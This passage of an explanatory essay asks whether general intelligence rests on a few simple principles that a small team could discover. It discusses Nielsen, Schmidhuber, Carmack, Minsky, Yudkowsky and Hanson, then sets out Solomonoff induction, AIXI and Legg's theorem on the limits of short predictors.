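# Is general intelligence simple, and could a small team discover its principles?

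## What does it mean to say that intelligence is simple?

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across very many domains, including new ones, at or above human level. Building machines that have it has been an aim of artificial intelligence since the field was named in the 1950s, and researchers have disagreed for about as long about what they are looking for. Some expect a few principles that will look simple once found, as the law of gravity does now. Some of these researchers also think a small team could find them. Others expect a large collection of different mechanisms with no common core. Still others think that ideas are easy to come by and that progress depends on computing power.

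Whether general intelligence is simple affects how a breakthrough would arrive. If only a few short ideas are missing, it could come quickly and from almost anywhere. If the work is long, or needs enormous computing power, it will more likely come gradually and from rich organisations. But people in this debate use "simple" to mean several things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

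### What the designer writes and what the network learns

Most AI systems today are neural networks, which are made of small, connected calculating units called artificial neurons. In the textbook version, each unit multiplies each of its input numbers by a *weight*, adds up the results and a constant called a bias, and converts the total into an output between 0 and 1. The weights determine what the network does, so a network that can read handwriting would produce noise if its weights were replaced with random ones.

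*Training* is the automatic search for good weights. A training program feeds the network some examples, measures how wrong the outputs are, and works out for every weight whether raising or lowering it would shrink the error. It then nudges them all:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × (change in error per unit change in that weight)

The learning rate is a number, chosen by the designer, that sets the size of the nudge. The program repeats this step many times with fresh examples. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) this takes.

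The physicist Michael Nielsen presents a 74-line program that trains a neural network to read handwritten digits in *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*, the opening chapter of his online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* (2015). He used training instead of hand-written rules because a rule such as "a 9 has a loop at the top" has many exceptions in real handwriting. The network has 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a small image, then a layer of 100 neurons, then 10 outputs, one for each digit. After thirty passes through 50,000 labelled images, the network from the best of three runs correctly identified 96.59% of 10,000 images it had not trained on.

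By then the network contained 79,510 learned numbers (79,400 weights and 110 biases), and nobody had chosen any of them. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight per example, training took roughly 700 billion FLOP, which an ordinary 2015 computer could do in well under an hour. The largest models today have many billions of weights and take more than a trillion times as much computation to train.

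Most of the debate depends on the distinction between core principles and learned content, which the example illustrates. *Core principles* are what a designer must specify before learning starts, namely the learning rule, the architecture and the goal. Here these are the nudging formula, the three layers, and the instruction to match the labels. *Learned content* is what the system acquires from data or experience, here the 79,510 numbers. Nielsen concludes that "all the complexity is learned", and that a simple learning algorithm with good training data can equal or beat a sophisticated algorithm.

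So the core principles of intelligence could be simple even if what it learns is very complicated. An undated Usenet post, *What do you think?*, predicted that very simple learning algorithms would build machines too complex for any human to understand. Nielsen raises the same possibility and adds that researchers might build an artificial intelligence this way without understanding either it or the brain.

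Theories of the brain divide in a similar way. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* contrasts the "universal learner" hypothesis, that one general learning algorithm produces most of the brain's abilities, with "evolved modularity", the view that the brain is a messy collection of specialized mechanisms that learning only adjusts. Supporters of both can agree that an adult brain is extremely complicated, but they disagree about how much of that complexity was there before learning began.

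### Four meanings of "simple"

Even with learned content set aside, "the core principles are simple" can mean at least four things.

1. *Short program.* The principles fit into little code. The strict measure is Kolmogorov complexity: the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object.
2. *Few insights.* Reaching the principles takes a small number of new ideas, where an insight is one new idea that a competent researcher could not have filled in as routine work.
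3. *Clear in hindsight.* Once somebody has found the principles, other people can learn them without great trouble.
4. *Easy to find.* Getting from present knowledge to the principles takes little time, luck or talent.

These kinds of simplicity don't always occur together. Programmers who compete to write the shortest possible code produce programs that hardly anyone can read, so shortness does not guarantee clarity. A long program may contain one insight and a great deal of routine work. The history of biology shows that ideas that are clear in hindsight can be very hard to discover, yet people most often make the mistake of assuming that such ideas are easy to find.

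Natural selection takes three sentences to state. Offspring differ from one another and pass on many of their differences. Parents produce more young than can survive. Traits that help their bearers survive and breed therefore spread, and over enough generations species change. The idea requires no mathematics, and animal breeders had used selection for centuries. Yet Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, 172 years after Isaac Newton's *Principia*, which is a far harder book. The Roman poet Lucretius came close to the idea in the first century BC, but he pictured unfit creatures dying out once, in the distant past, rather than continually.

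The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley recalled his reaction on grasping Darwin's central idea: "How extremely stupid not to have thought of that!" The page *How Extremely Stupid* traces the remark to an 1887 essay, in which Huxley also admits that in 1857 he had no answer of his own to the question of where species came from. He compares himself to the companions of Columbus, who saw how to stand an egg on its end only after Columbus had done it. Huxley was remembering a reaction from almost thirty years earlier, and the scholarly article *Darwin's theory of natural selection and its moral purpose* calls the remark "famous but puzzling". He had known several earlier theories of how species change, so he had already considered the problem.

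Part of the delay came from missing groundwork rather than a lack of cleverness. Natural selection takes a very long time, and geologists such as Charles Lyell made the case for an ancient Earth only in the decades before Darwin wrote. Alfred Russel Wallace then reached the same idea independently, which suggests that the missing groundwork had been the main obstacle. The short statement of the principle also left much undone. Darwin had no correct account of heredity, and most of the work in the *Origin* went into showing how much of the living world the principle could explain.

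The education writer Stephen Downes passes on one author's view that a smart teenager could understand any single idea in today's language models. That may well be right, but it is evidence that the ideas are easy to understand once found, and we can't infer from it how long the next one will take to find.

Nielsen's digit reader is a small example of the same point. It works when the learning rate is 3.0. At 0.001, it correctly identifies only 21% of the test images after the same thirty passes through the training data, and a smaller version does no better than guessing at a rate of 100. The correct setting is a single short number, but Nielsen points out that somebody meeting the problem for the first time would see only bad output, and could as easily blame the architecture, the starting weights or a shortage of data.

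### Finding the principles and building the system

The claim about small teams also has two parts. The first is that a small team, meaning about ten people or fewer working on the decisive idea, might find the principles of general intelligence. The second is that the same people could also build a system that has it.

In *microgpt* (2026), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy presents 200 lines of Python that train and run a tiny language model of the kind behind ChatGPT, and remarks that "everything else is just efficiency". One person can therefore write down the whole algorithm, and many more can read it in an afternoon. But none of them could produce a leading commercial model on a laptop, because the "efficiency" includes huge collections of text, warehouses of specialised chips and the engineers who keep them running.

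Whether the two claims are true or false together depends on how a new principle would affect the cost of training a generally intelligent system. If an ordinary computer were enough, the people who discovered the principle could also build the system. If training still required a giant data centre, they would have to find someone who owned one, and that owner would have a large say in what happened next.

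### Nielsen's version of the question

The appendix to Nielsen's textbook, *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, is a good test of these distinctions because its answer looks contradictory without them.

Nielsen first argues from precedent. In the sixteenth century, people saw stars that moved regularly, planets that wandered, and comets that appeared without warning. It would have seemed foolishly optimistic to expect one small set of principles to explain them all. Newton's theory of gravitation later did so, and it also explained the tides and the flight of projectiles. Mendeleev's periodic table brought order to a vast range of chemical substances, and a few rules of quantum mechanics later explained the table. Nielsen concludes that the apparent complexity of what brains do is a poor reason to rule out a simple explanation.

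The precedents support that modest conclusion but not much more, since a list of triumphs doesn't show how often such hopes fail. DeepMind's AlphaFold succeeded at predicting protein shapes by using a large network fitted to well over 100,000 measured structures, and no compact law of folding came out of it. Even a short principle needs a body of facts to work on. Newton's law of gravitation fits on one line, but it predicts nothing about the solar system until someone adds the masses, positions and speeds of the planets.

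Nielsen takes seriously the opposite possibility, that human intelligence may rest on many fundamentally distinct mechanisms, which evolved under different pressures. He finds the available evidence inconclusive, including his own rough count of the genetic information behind the brain, and admits to a "prejudice" in favour of a simple algorithm. But he does not believe anyone will ever find a really short program for artificial intelligence, by which he means one of up to a thousand lines of Python, C or Lisp. He also doubts that any easily described neural network would achieve it.

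The two statements are consistent if "simple" can mean more than one thing. Nielsen expects the ideas behind intelligence to be clear in hindsight, but he doubts that a short program could produce it. He also thinks it will take many insights, and that there is "a long way to go" before anyone has them all.

### A thousand lines of what?

Checking a limit of a thousand lines against real systems requires a rule for what to count. The line count of Nielsen's own digit reader, for example, depends heavily on that rule.

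| What one counts | Size for the digit reader |
|---|---|
| Training program | 74 lines |
| Settings typed in at run time | 6 numbers |
| NumPy, the library that does the matrix arithmetic | far longer than the program |
| Training images | 50,000 images, or 39.2 million pixel values, plus labels |
| Learned weights and biases | 79,510 numbers |

Someone who only wanted to use the trained reader would not need the training program. They would need a few lines of code to run it and the learned numbers, which would fill nearly eighty thousand lines if printed one to a line. Whether the machine falls far below the threshold or far above it therefore depends on whether we count the training program or the learned numbers.

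If weights count, the threshold is hardly worth discussing, because even this toy digit reader fails it and no one expects general intelligence to need fewer learned numbers than reading digits. If only the training program counts, a thousand lines is a serious limit that a system might meet. Nielsen's phrase, a program that "implements artificial intelligence", could mean either one that is intelligent when it starts or one that becomes intelligent after training.

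Libraries are the easier problem. NumPy makes the arithmetic fast and convenient, but a programmer could replace the few operations that the digit reader uses with plain code, and Karpathy's 200 lines use no outside library at all. (They do still need a Python interpreter, which is itself a large program.)

It is harder to decide whether to count data as part of a program's complexity. For the question of who could discover the core principles, it makes sense to leave data out, since the designer does not have to invent them. But people wrote those digits and supplied the correct answers. A learner trained on human writing receives the products of human intelligence, so its short program may owe some of its success to complexity in the data. A thousand-line program that became intelligent from raw experience would be much stronger evidence that intelligence is simple than one that needed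 a large body of human writing.

### Optimism as a research policy

Nielsen doubts that the thousand-line program exists, but he recommends looking for it anyway. He argues that unjustified optimism is often more productive than better-justified pessimism, because optimists try things. People who look for an extremely simple algorithm may learn enough to write a longer one that works.

This is reasonable advice for a researcher, at least while others are trying something else, but it has no bearing on whether the simple algorithm exists. Nielsen is open about that, though readers can easily miss it. Anyone who has to plan for the arrival of such a system needs a probability, which this encouragement doesn't provide.

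The appendix ends with a story about the mathematician and computer scientist Jack Schwartz. The mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota, who was present, writes in *Light Shadows* (1996) that it happened in the mid-1980s, during a discussion in which enthusiasts and critics of AI had given up all pretence of logical argument. Eventually everyone noticed that Schwartz had not spoken. "Well," he said, "some of these developments may lie one hundred Nobel prizes away."

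Schwartz, whom Nielsen calls an outsider to the debate, knew the subject well. According to *Jacob Theodore Schwartz* (Davis and Schonberg, 2011), he had founded New York University's computer science department and then its robotics laboratory, and from 1987 he spent two years running the computing office of DARPA, the American military research agency. His figure of a hundred was part of a quip and isn't a serious estimate. Taken literally, at three science prizes a year, it would amount to about 33 years of the best work in physics, chemistry and medicine combined.

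Nielsen reads the remark as a call to search for simple, powerful ideas while accepting that AI will need many of them. On that reading, a small team could find one of the hundred ideas, but ninety-nine would remain. Rota remembers that the remark calmed the whole room, with the AI people feeling that Schwartz had granted them scientific standing and their opponents feeling vindicated.

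## Who has said that intelligence is simple, and who has denied it?

If general intelligence requires a hundred Nobel prizes' worth of discoveries, as Schwartz suggested, it is out of reach of any single team. Other people have given much smaller estimates, some in lines of code and some in the number of ideas still missing. But people who expect a short program don't always expect a small team to succeed.

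### From ten lines to tens of thousands

The lowest figure comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who helped develop LSTM, a type of neural network later used on billions of smartphones. In *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2017 interview, BCG asked him for a belief that 95% of humanity would reject. He answered that the essence of intelligence fits into "ten lines of pseudocode or something", including everything needed to build a system that keeps improving itself. He had believed this since the 1970s and 1980s, and published his first concrete algorithms for it in his 1987 diploma thesis.

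Pseudocode outlines a program for human readers, and one line can stand for thousands of lines of real code, so the ten-line claim is more about ideas than about length. It also covers only the learner, which Schmidhuber expected to need a great deal of hardware. He estimated that a human cortex had 100,000 times as many connections as the artificial networks of the day. Computing was becoming ten times cheaper every five years, so networks of that size would become affordable after 25 years, in 2041.

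His main reason is mathematical. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, an email interview from about 2011, he describes programs that are provably optimal in a certain theoretical sense, including his own Gödel machine, which can rewrite any part of its code once it has proved that the change will help. He concludes that "there already exists the blueprint of a Universal AI". He also concedes that such programs carry a fixed overhead in running time, and that many real-world problems are too small to make this overhead negligible. A short program that is provably optimal in this sense can therefore still be too slow to use.

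The programmer John Carmack, who co-founded the company that made the video games *Doom* and *Quake*, gave a larger figure in early 2023. In Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A*, he predicts that the source code for artificial general intelligence (AGI) will be "a few tens of thousands of lines", which one person could write. The Chrome browser has 20 to 30 million lines. At a hundred lines a day, one programmer would need ten months to write 30,000 lines and more than 500 years to write Chrome.

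Carmack gives two reasons. First, the human genome is small, and he assigns only about 40 megabytes of it to the brain. Second, the core code of famous AI systems such as GPT-3 and AlphaFold is thousands of lines long, excluding the general-purpose software underneath. Karpathy's 200-line language model supports the second reason, but only for the kind of system that already exists. People disagree about whether a generally intelligent system needs much more code.

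Carmack also thought that about half a dozen insights were missing. While he was catching up on the field, Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist at OpenAI, gave him a list of about 40 research papers and told him they covered 90% of what mattered. Carmack worked through them, and he describes the progress of the previous decade as "a handful of relatively simple ideas". Those ideas are clear in hindsight, but he did not expect to find the missing ones easily, and he put his own chance of success at "a couple percent". He thought one person could write the program, but that any particular person was unlikely to work out what to write.

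François Chollet, who created the Keras software library and the ARC tests of abstract reasoning, reportedly said in a podcast on 27 March 2026 that true AGI might be a codebase of under 10,000 lines that operates on a large knowledge base. This account comes from Summify's *François Chollet*, a machine-written summary of the episode, Lightcone's *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI* (2026). Y Combinator, which produced the episode, titled one of its chapters "Could AGI Fit in 10,000 Lines of Code?" The figure excludes the knowledge base, which is learned content, so it puts no limit on the size of the whole system.

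Chollet wants to replace the long lists of weights in neural networks with short symbolic programs, and his company, Ndea, is looking for a way to find them automatically. According to the same summary, he gives this approach a 10 to 15% chance of working. It relies on the principle of minimum description length, by which the shortest model that fits some data is the most likely to hold for new data. This is a reason to expect the models that the system learns to be short. But the program that searches for them could still be long, because a usable search has to skip nearly all of the enormous number of possible programs.

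These figures look less radical next to Nielsen's threshold of a thousand lines. Carmack's estimate and most of the range Chollet allows are compatible with Nielsen's view, and only Schmidhuber clearly contradicts it.

### One damned thing after another

Marvin Minsky, a founder of MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, thought there was no short list of principles to find. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), he asks what magical trick makes people intelligent and answers, "The trick is that there is no trick." He thought the power of intelligence comes from its diversity, not from any single perfect principle.

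Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert pictured the mind as a society of *agents*, a theory the sociologist Sherry Turkle describes in *Artificial Intelligence* (1988), a special issue of the journal Daedalus. Each agent is "dumb" and knows only one thing. Some recognise objects, some produce anger, and some are censors, which suppress thoughts that would lead to paradox. Intelligent behaviour comes from their conflicts. Turkle points out a weakness in theories like this one, since they explain the mind by supposing that it contains many smaller minds. Making the agents dumb avoids this problem, but then somebody has to specify a very large number of them.

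The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in the same issue, recalls a 1978 debate at Tufts University. The linguist Noam Chomsky attacked a program meant to understand everyday conversation using a jumble of ordinary knowledge. He eventually conceded that the mind might consist of hundreds or thousands of makeshift devices, but he thought psychology would then not be "interesting". It would be interesting only if it had a few deep laws, like physics, or no laws at all. Minsky replied that Chomsky had overlooked a third interesting possibility, that psychology could be like engineering. The comparison suits Minsky's theory because engineers understand every part of a car even though no single principle explains it.

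The philosopher Hilary Putnam asked in an essay whether the mind has a "Master Program". He borrowed the biologist François Jacob's comparison of evolution to a tinker who tries spare parts in different machines and occasionally gets something that works. If evolution produced human intelligence this way, intelligence may be the sum of billions of small adjustments. Work on AI would then be "one damned thing after another", a phrase Putnam took from the field itself, and researchers might never get very far.

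Putnam doubted the idea of a Master Program mainly because nobody had found the rules of induction, the reasoning that goes from past cases to new ones. One of his examples comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. As far as anyone knows, nobody who has entered Emerson Hall at Harvard could speak Inuit. A naive rule of induction would therefore predict that an Inuit speaker who walks in will lose his language. Any child knows better, but it is hard to write down a general rule that rejects this inference and accepts the good ones. The child relies on the background knowledge that people don't forget a language by entering a building. A machine would need that piece of knowledge and an enormous number of others.

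Putnam saw two ways to give a machine background knowledge. Researchers could write everything down, which would take generations, or they could build a machine that learned from people as a child does, perhaps by a general method that works for any topic. He allowed that such a method might exist, but he saw nobody with "any interesting ideas" about it, and he suggested that *Daedalus* wait until someone had one before publishing an issue on AI. Researchers have since met much of this challenge with language models, which pick up this sort of knowledge from text through the same learning rule for every topic.

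Putnam's argument from evolution is also narrower than it first seems. He doubted that there was a single master principle, but in an endnote he grants that a great many principles might still explain how the parts that evolution produced work together.

In the essay "One AI or Many?", Papert complained that AI researchers of every school were looking for one universal mechanism. He thought they would learn more from the differences between kinds of knowing. Even if one mechanism plays a part in everything the mind does, he argued, it does not explain all of it, just as knowing how life began doesn't tell a biologist how tigers came to have stripes.

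Even if Papert was right about this, the core principles could still be simple. A single learning rule might produce both chess playing and falling in love, and someone who knew the rule would understand neither. His argument therefore works against Schmidhuber only if "the essence of intelligence" means an explanation of particular abilities, rather than a short recipe for building something that has them.

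Papert also had a practical doubt, warning that neural networks that succeeded on toy problems would scale very badly, because he and Minsky had proved in their book *Perceptrons* (1969) that combining tasks in one simple network can make them harder than the separate tasks by an arbitrarily large factor. Even on a toy problem, one network of the 1980s needed 2,232 rounds of training to learn to tell whether two inputs, each a zero or a one, were different, although there are only four possible cases. Papert was wrong about scaling, since networks with many billions of weights now hold conversations and write software.

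### A complex mind from a small team

Some people in the early online communities devoted to AGI thought that intelligence was complicated but that building it did not require a large organisation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist, helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI) in July 2000. He also started SL4, a mailing list about the most extreme future technologies.

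Yudkowsky at first thought that smarter-than-human AI was too complex for any single project with realistic funding to build. In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), he aimed to reach it by 2010 and preferably by 2005. He expected the work to take a huge amount of brilliant programming and design, and he rejected the idea that "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware" would be enough. Under his plan, volunteers would write the core as open-source software, and an industry would grow up around practical uses such as tools for finding bugs.

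Yudkowsky soon changed the plan but kept the belief behind it. By April 2001 he had added a note declaring much of the document obsolete. The Institute now intended to have a private research team design the AI instead of using open-source development, and it might not need an industry. He explained that with a better understanding of the problem, the Institute might need fewer resources than he had thought.

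*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) calls intelligence "the complex expression of a complex set of principles". Yudkowsky accuses AI researchers of "physics envy", the hope that one process would explain everything about the mind as an equation can in physics. He thinks this made them wasteful, because each project tested one idea as the secret of intelligence, and when that idea failed as a complete answer, later projects dropped it instead of reusing the good parts. He argues that real intelligence depends on many specialised parts that need one another, so losing one can disable the whole, as losing the heart kills a person.

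Yudkowsky thought a small team could succeed despite this complexity by building a *seed AI*, a program that starts out less intelligent than a human but can redesign itself. Evolution has no foresight, so each part of the brain had to bring some immediate benefit when it evolved. Human designers could plan the parts together, write a crude version of each, and then let the program help with the rest. He warned that even a crude mind might need "a tremendous amount of functional complexity". The plan therefore depended on the program starting to improve itself while it was still small enough for a few people to write.

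Yudkowsky expected those few people to be exceptional. *Yudkowsky and MIRI* (2017), a blog post, reproduces parts of a 2003 recruitment page in which he warned that there might be few places for "nongeniuses" and wrote that he was tempted to call a doctorate in AI "negatively useful". In 2017 he told the blogger that he saw the page roughly as a scientist sees an old paper the field has moved past.

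Others in these communities argued about team size for reasons that also had little to do with simplicity. In September 2005 Michael Wilson wrote that the first AGI might well be the work of "one mad genius", with helpers who followed instructions and designed the less central parts. He favoured a single architect because he thought AGI was very hard to understand and extremely hard to explain. He said the problem didn't divide into pieces that people could work on separately, and that his own experience of designing an AGI with others had been discouraging.

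Corwin (2005), in *Fwd*, a message to SL4, replied that he could think of no complex part of the modern world whose final design came from one person. Although Google looks like two graduate students' simple idea, other people designed the clusters of computers it ran on, the file system that held its database, and the software that divided the work among the machines. Their designs shaped what the company could do in ways the founders had not planned. Corwin thought that AI would likewise involve many engineering and ordinary software design problems, and that a person working alone would get stuck or run out of ideas.

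If Corwin was right, building AGI is more like a vast engineering project than an unsolved theorem, although he did not think it needed anything as large as a Microsoft business unit. His example of Google also fits the distinction between finding the principles and building the system, since two people had the central idea and many others made it work for the whole web.

### Ten missing insights

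By 2011 Yudkowsky had a rough estimate of how many principles were still missing. That June, he debated the economist Robin Hanson at the trading firm Jane Street. He described how a team in a basement could build an AI that can reprogram itself by adding some deep insights of its own to what others have published.

In his June 2011 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky guessed that building a mind would take about ten deep mathematical insights, and ruled out both one and a thousand. Both transcripts include this guess, but they differ on an earlier sentence. In *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, he appears to claim that it will probably take 1,000. In the full transcript in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), that sentence begins "What we can't say about it", so he was rejecting that number, as his later guess confirms.

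Yudkowsky reached the figure by using an MIT encyclopedia of cognitive science to judge what researchers did and didn't understand about the mind, then asking how many more advances would fill the gaps. His unit was the advance in understanding causality in Judea Pearl's *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*. He admitted that this was intuitive and hard to quantify. The method also misses any gaps that nobody has noticed, since an encyclopedia can't list them, and its unit is large. Pearl's book is more than 500 pages long and contains many new ideas, so ten advances on that scale could easily mean a hundred smaller insights.

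Even a few insights could take a long time. A commenter on the *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* counted in similar units, such as Pearl's work on causality or the whole of information theory, and thought that AI needed three to seven more, with one arriving about every 25 years. At that rate, seven would take 175 years and Yudkowsky's ten would take 250. Another commenter objected that the number of researchers keeps growing, so the rate need not stay constant. That is a good objection, but it doesn't settle how long the insights would take.

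Later in the debate, Hanson asked how many further changes as powerful as the one that gave humans language and culture a new AI would need to outcompete everyone else. Yudkowsky suggested that "one or two" insights might be enough. The two earlier estimates answered a different question.

Hanson thought that minds are powerful mainly because they contain a huge number of useful things. He compared a mind to New York, which is a great city because so many people do so many specific things there. Somebody could lay out a better-designed city in the desert, but few people would move to it. Earlier in the debate, in 2008, he had written that most tools also need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users. His example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed the public the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart foresaw much of modern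 computing, but his tools did not make his team radically more productive, and he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s.

The comparison with New York has held up less well than the one with Engelbart. Networks now learn much of the content Hanson had in mind from human writing, so designers don't have to supply it piece by piece. But designers still have to come up with the small insights themselves, and learning content from text doesn't reduce the number of those insights.

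Yudkowsky's policy on secrecy makes sense only if the insights are few and large. He said the Institute would keep its most important insights private and "hope that everyone else releases their results". If success depends on ten ideas, a team that publishes one gives its rivals a tenth of the answer. But a secretive team loses more than it gains if progress depends on thousands of small improvements. Hanson pointed out that firms choose to settle in Silicon Valley even though they know their secrets will leak, because other firms' secrets leak to them in return.

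### Why small teams like the idea

People with few resources have a reason to hope that intelligence is simple. Yudkowsky made this point about the founders of AI. They planned small projects on computers less powerful than later pocket calculators, so he was not surprised that they adopted theories that promised success with such means. A critic could say the same of his own Institute, which expected to start with one or two full-time developers and soon decided that a private team might be enough.

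Papert, writing in Daedalus, traced the search for a universal mechanism to AI's founders and sponsors. Many of the founders were mathematicians, who brought a taste for universal results to the field, and sponsors liked to hear that their money would produce more than the immediate product.

Outsiders have their own reason to say that intelligence is simple. Someone without a laboratory can't make thousands of engineering improvements, but might find one overlooked idea. Carmack told Dallas Innovates that the leading companies all hired from the same pool of academics and could reproduce one another's work within a couple of months. He proposed to look elsewhere, drawing on his background in systems engineering and his interest in neglected work from the 1970s to the 1990s. That is a sound argument for having a few people like him, even if each of them will probably fail.

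A commenter on the Schmidhuber interview suspected a cruder bias. In a survey at an AGI conference, researchers mostly expected AGI within the next few decades, about the length of their own careers, and thought it much less likely to arrive after that. The commenter thought many of them believed that their own approach had a good chance of working and that nobody could build AGI if they couldn't.

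Optimism can also be worthwhile, as Nielsen argued. Carmack reasoned that a couple of per cent chance at something worth trillions of dollars is not a bad bet. Two per cent of one trillion dollars is $20 billion, a thousand times the $20 million that investors had put into his company. A person can therefore reasonably spend ten years on an idea they expect to fail.

None of these motives makes the belief false, and its opponents had motives too. Papert admitted that "some hostility" lay behind *Perceptrons*, and that he and Minsky had disliked seeing research money go to neural networks. The book's theorems about the limits of very simple networks still hold, but it also gave many readers the false impression that neural networks in general were a dead end.

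## Can a short program be a general predictor?

Minsky and Papert's theorems apply to one kind of very simple network. Other mathematicians have proved theorems about all possible learning programs, and people on both sides of the debate about simplicity cite these theorems. Most of them are about prediction, in which a program reads a sequence of symbols one at a time and guesses the next one.

Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist at Google DeepMind, explains in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview *Marcus Hutter* that guessing the next symbol matters a lot to intelligence because an agent with no idea what its actions will do can't tell good actions from bad ones. Hutter and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Achieving goals also takes planning, but every plan depends on predictions, so a limit on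 prediction also limits intelligence.

### A perfect predictor in one line

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the mathematical theory of complexity, described an ideal predictor in 1964. *Solomonoff induction* uses every possible computer program whose output begins with the data seen so far. Each program gets a weight of 2 to the minus its length in bits, so one extra bit halves the weight. Schmidhuber (2010), in *The new AI is general and mathematically rigorous*, gives the total weight for some data x as:

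M(x) = sum of 2^(−length of p), over all programs p whose output starts with x

The predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is then M(x1) / M(x), where x1 means x followed by a 1.

Suppose the data are a hundred 1s, and that "print 1 forever" takes 10 bits while "print a hundred 1s, then 0s" takes 20. The shorter program gets 2^10 = 1,024 times as much weight, so if these were the only two programs, the probability of another 1 would be 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9%. The prediction still includes the longer program because it could turn out to be right.

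Solomonoff induction predicts nearly as well as any other predictor that a computer can run. A common penalty for a prediction is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the bit that occurred. The penalty is one bit for a probability of one half, and zero for a correct prediction made with certainty. A predictor whose program is l bits long has a weight of about 2^−l in Solomonoff's sum, so M(x), the probability Solomonoff induction gives to a sequence x, is at least about 2^−l times the probability that predictor gives to x. Taking logarithms, Solomonoff induction's total penalty is at most about l bits more than the other predictor's, however long the sequence. For a 1,000-bit program and a million predictions, the difference averages at most about a thousandth of a bit per prediction.

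Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, extended the idea from prediction to action. In his model, AIXI, each program q is a possible environment, which responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards. A *policy* is a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. AIXI follows the policy with the highest value of:

sum of 2^(−length of q) × (total reward the policy earns in q), over all programs q that fit the agent's experience

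This is what Hutter means when he says that intelligence can be described "in one single equation". Somebody still has to supply the rewards.

No computer can evaluate either formula. To work out M(x), it would have to determine which programs will eventually print x, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell a slow program from one that will never finish. A computer could run all the programs side by side and keep improving its estimate, but it could never determine how close the estimate was, because a program that has printed nothing for a billion steps might still print x. Hutter said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that this way of searching for the shortest program is "completely impractical".

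A short formula doesn't always give us a short program. For example, "the shortest program that prints this file" clearly describes a program, but no program can find it for every file. Solomonoff induction and AIXI support Schmidhuber's belief that intelligence fits into ten lines only if some version of them that a computer can run is also short.

### Legg's theorem

Legg (2006) asked whether such a version exists in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* He made the task as easy as he could by giving the predictor unlimited time, memory and data, and by counting a sequence as learned if the predictor eventually stops making mistakes. A predictor here is any program that takes a finite string of bits and always returns a guess at the next bit.

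Even so, he proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence of Kolmogorov complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least n, minus a fixed number of bits that doesn't depend on n. For any given predictor, the proof constructs a sequence that the predictor always gets wrong.

Take the predictor "repeat the last bit, starting with 0", and let the sequence always do the opposite:

| Step | Prediction | Actual bit |
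|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |

The sequence is 101010..., which has a very short program: "print 10 for ever". The predictor gets every bit of it wrong.

The same construction works for any predictor p:

1. Write a program that runs p, outputs the opposite of its guess, adds that bit to the string and repeats.
2. The predictor p is wrong about every bit of this sequence, so it never learns it.
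3. The new program is p plus a few instructions for flipping bits and looping. The complexity of the sequence is therefore at most the complexity of p plus a small constant c.
4. If p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, this sequence must have a complexity above n. So the complexity of p is greater than n − c.

Patching the predictor doesn't help for long. Suppose a programmer adds a rule that if the last two bits differ, the predictor should expect them to keep alternating. The improved predictor learns 101010..., but a program that outputs the opposite of each prediction now produces 100110011001..., which the simple program "print 1001 for ever" also produces. Randomised guessing fails as well, because the opposing program can estimate the probabilities and choose the less likely bit.

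*Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) traces this style of argument to a 1963 paper by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who later doubted that the mind has a Master Program. Putnam used the argument against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to reduce scientific reasoning to formal rules. Legg extended it by measuring how complex the predictor has to be.

Legg also showed that a predictor of slightly more than n bits is enough. Of the programs with n bits or fewer, some produce output forever and the rest eventually stall. The predictor stores h, the number of programs that never stall. It runs all the programs side by side until h of them have printed enough bits, ignores the others, and copies one that matches the data. Writing down h takes about n bits, and the rest of the predictor is short.

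Legg's general predictor is complex in a different way from the one Minsky had in mind. It needs one very informative number rather than a large collection of specialised mechanisms. It uses the number to determine when to stop running programs that will never produce an output, and no algorithm can compute the number for every n.

Legg concluded that elegant and highly general theories of prediction "simply do not exist" if a computer must be able to carry them out. He added that beyond some n, probably around 1,000, mathematicians can't prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. If they could, a short program could search all proofs until it found one, then print the predictor. But the predictor has a complexity of at least about n, and a short program can't print anything that complex. For this reason, Legg expected the development of very general predictors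 to become mainly experimental. However, engineers can use a predictor without such a proof, and a 1,000-bit program is only about 125 characters long.

### Learning every sequence, or only some

Legg's theorem is about predictors that succeed on *every* sequence up to a given complexity. At 40 characters a line, Nielsen's thousand lines come to about 320,000 bits, and no predictor of that size can learn every sequence that slightly longer programs generate. But no person can learn all those sequences either, so a machine could match people in every subject without doing so.

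Short predictors can also learn some very complicated sequences. One example is a block of a million random bits repeated forever. The shortest program that generates this sequence is about a million bits long, because it has to contain the block. Yet a short predictor that looks for repetition will get everything right after seeing enough of the sequence, because it can copy the block from the data. *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* (Legg, Poland and Zeugmann, 2008) repeats the negative conclusion that no usable algorithm can learn "any computable data", but intelligence seems to require much less than that.

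A short program can even learn every sequence that comes from a program of at most l bits taking at most t steps per symbol. It works by exhaustive search:

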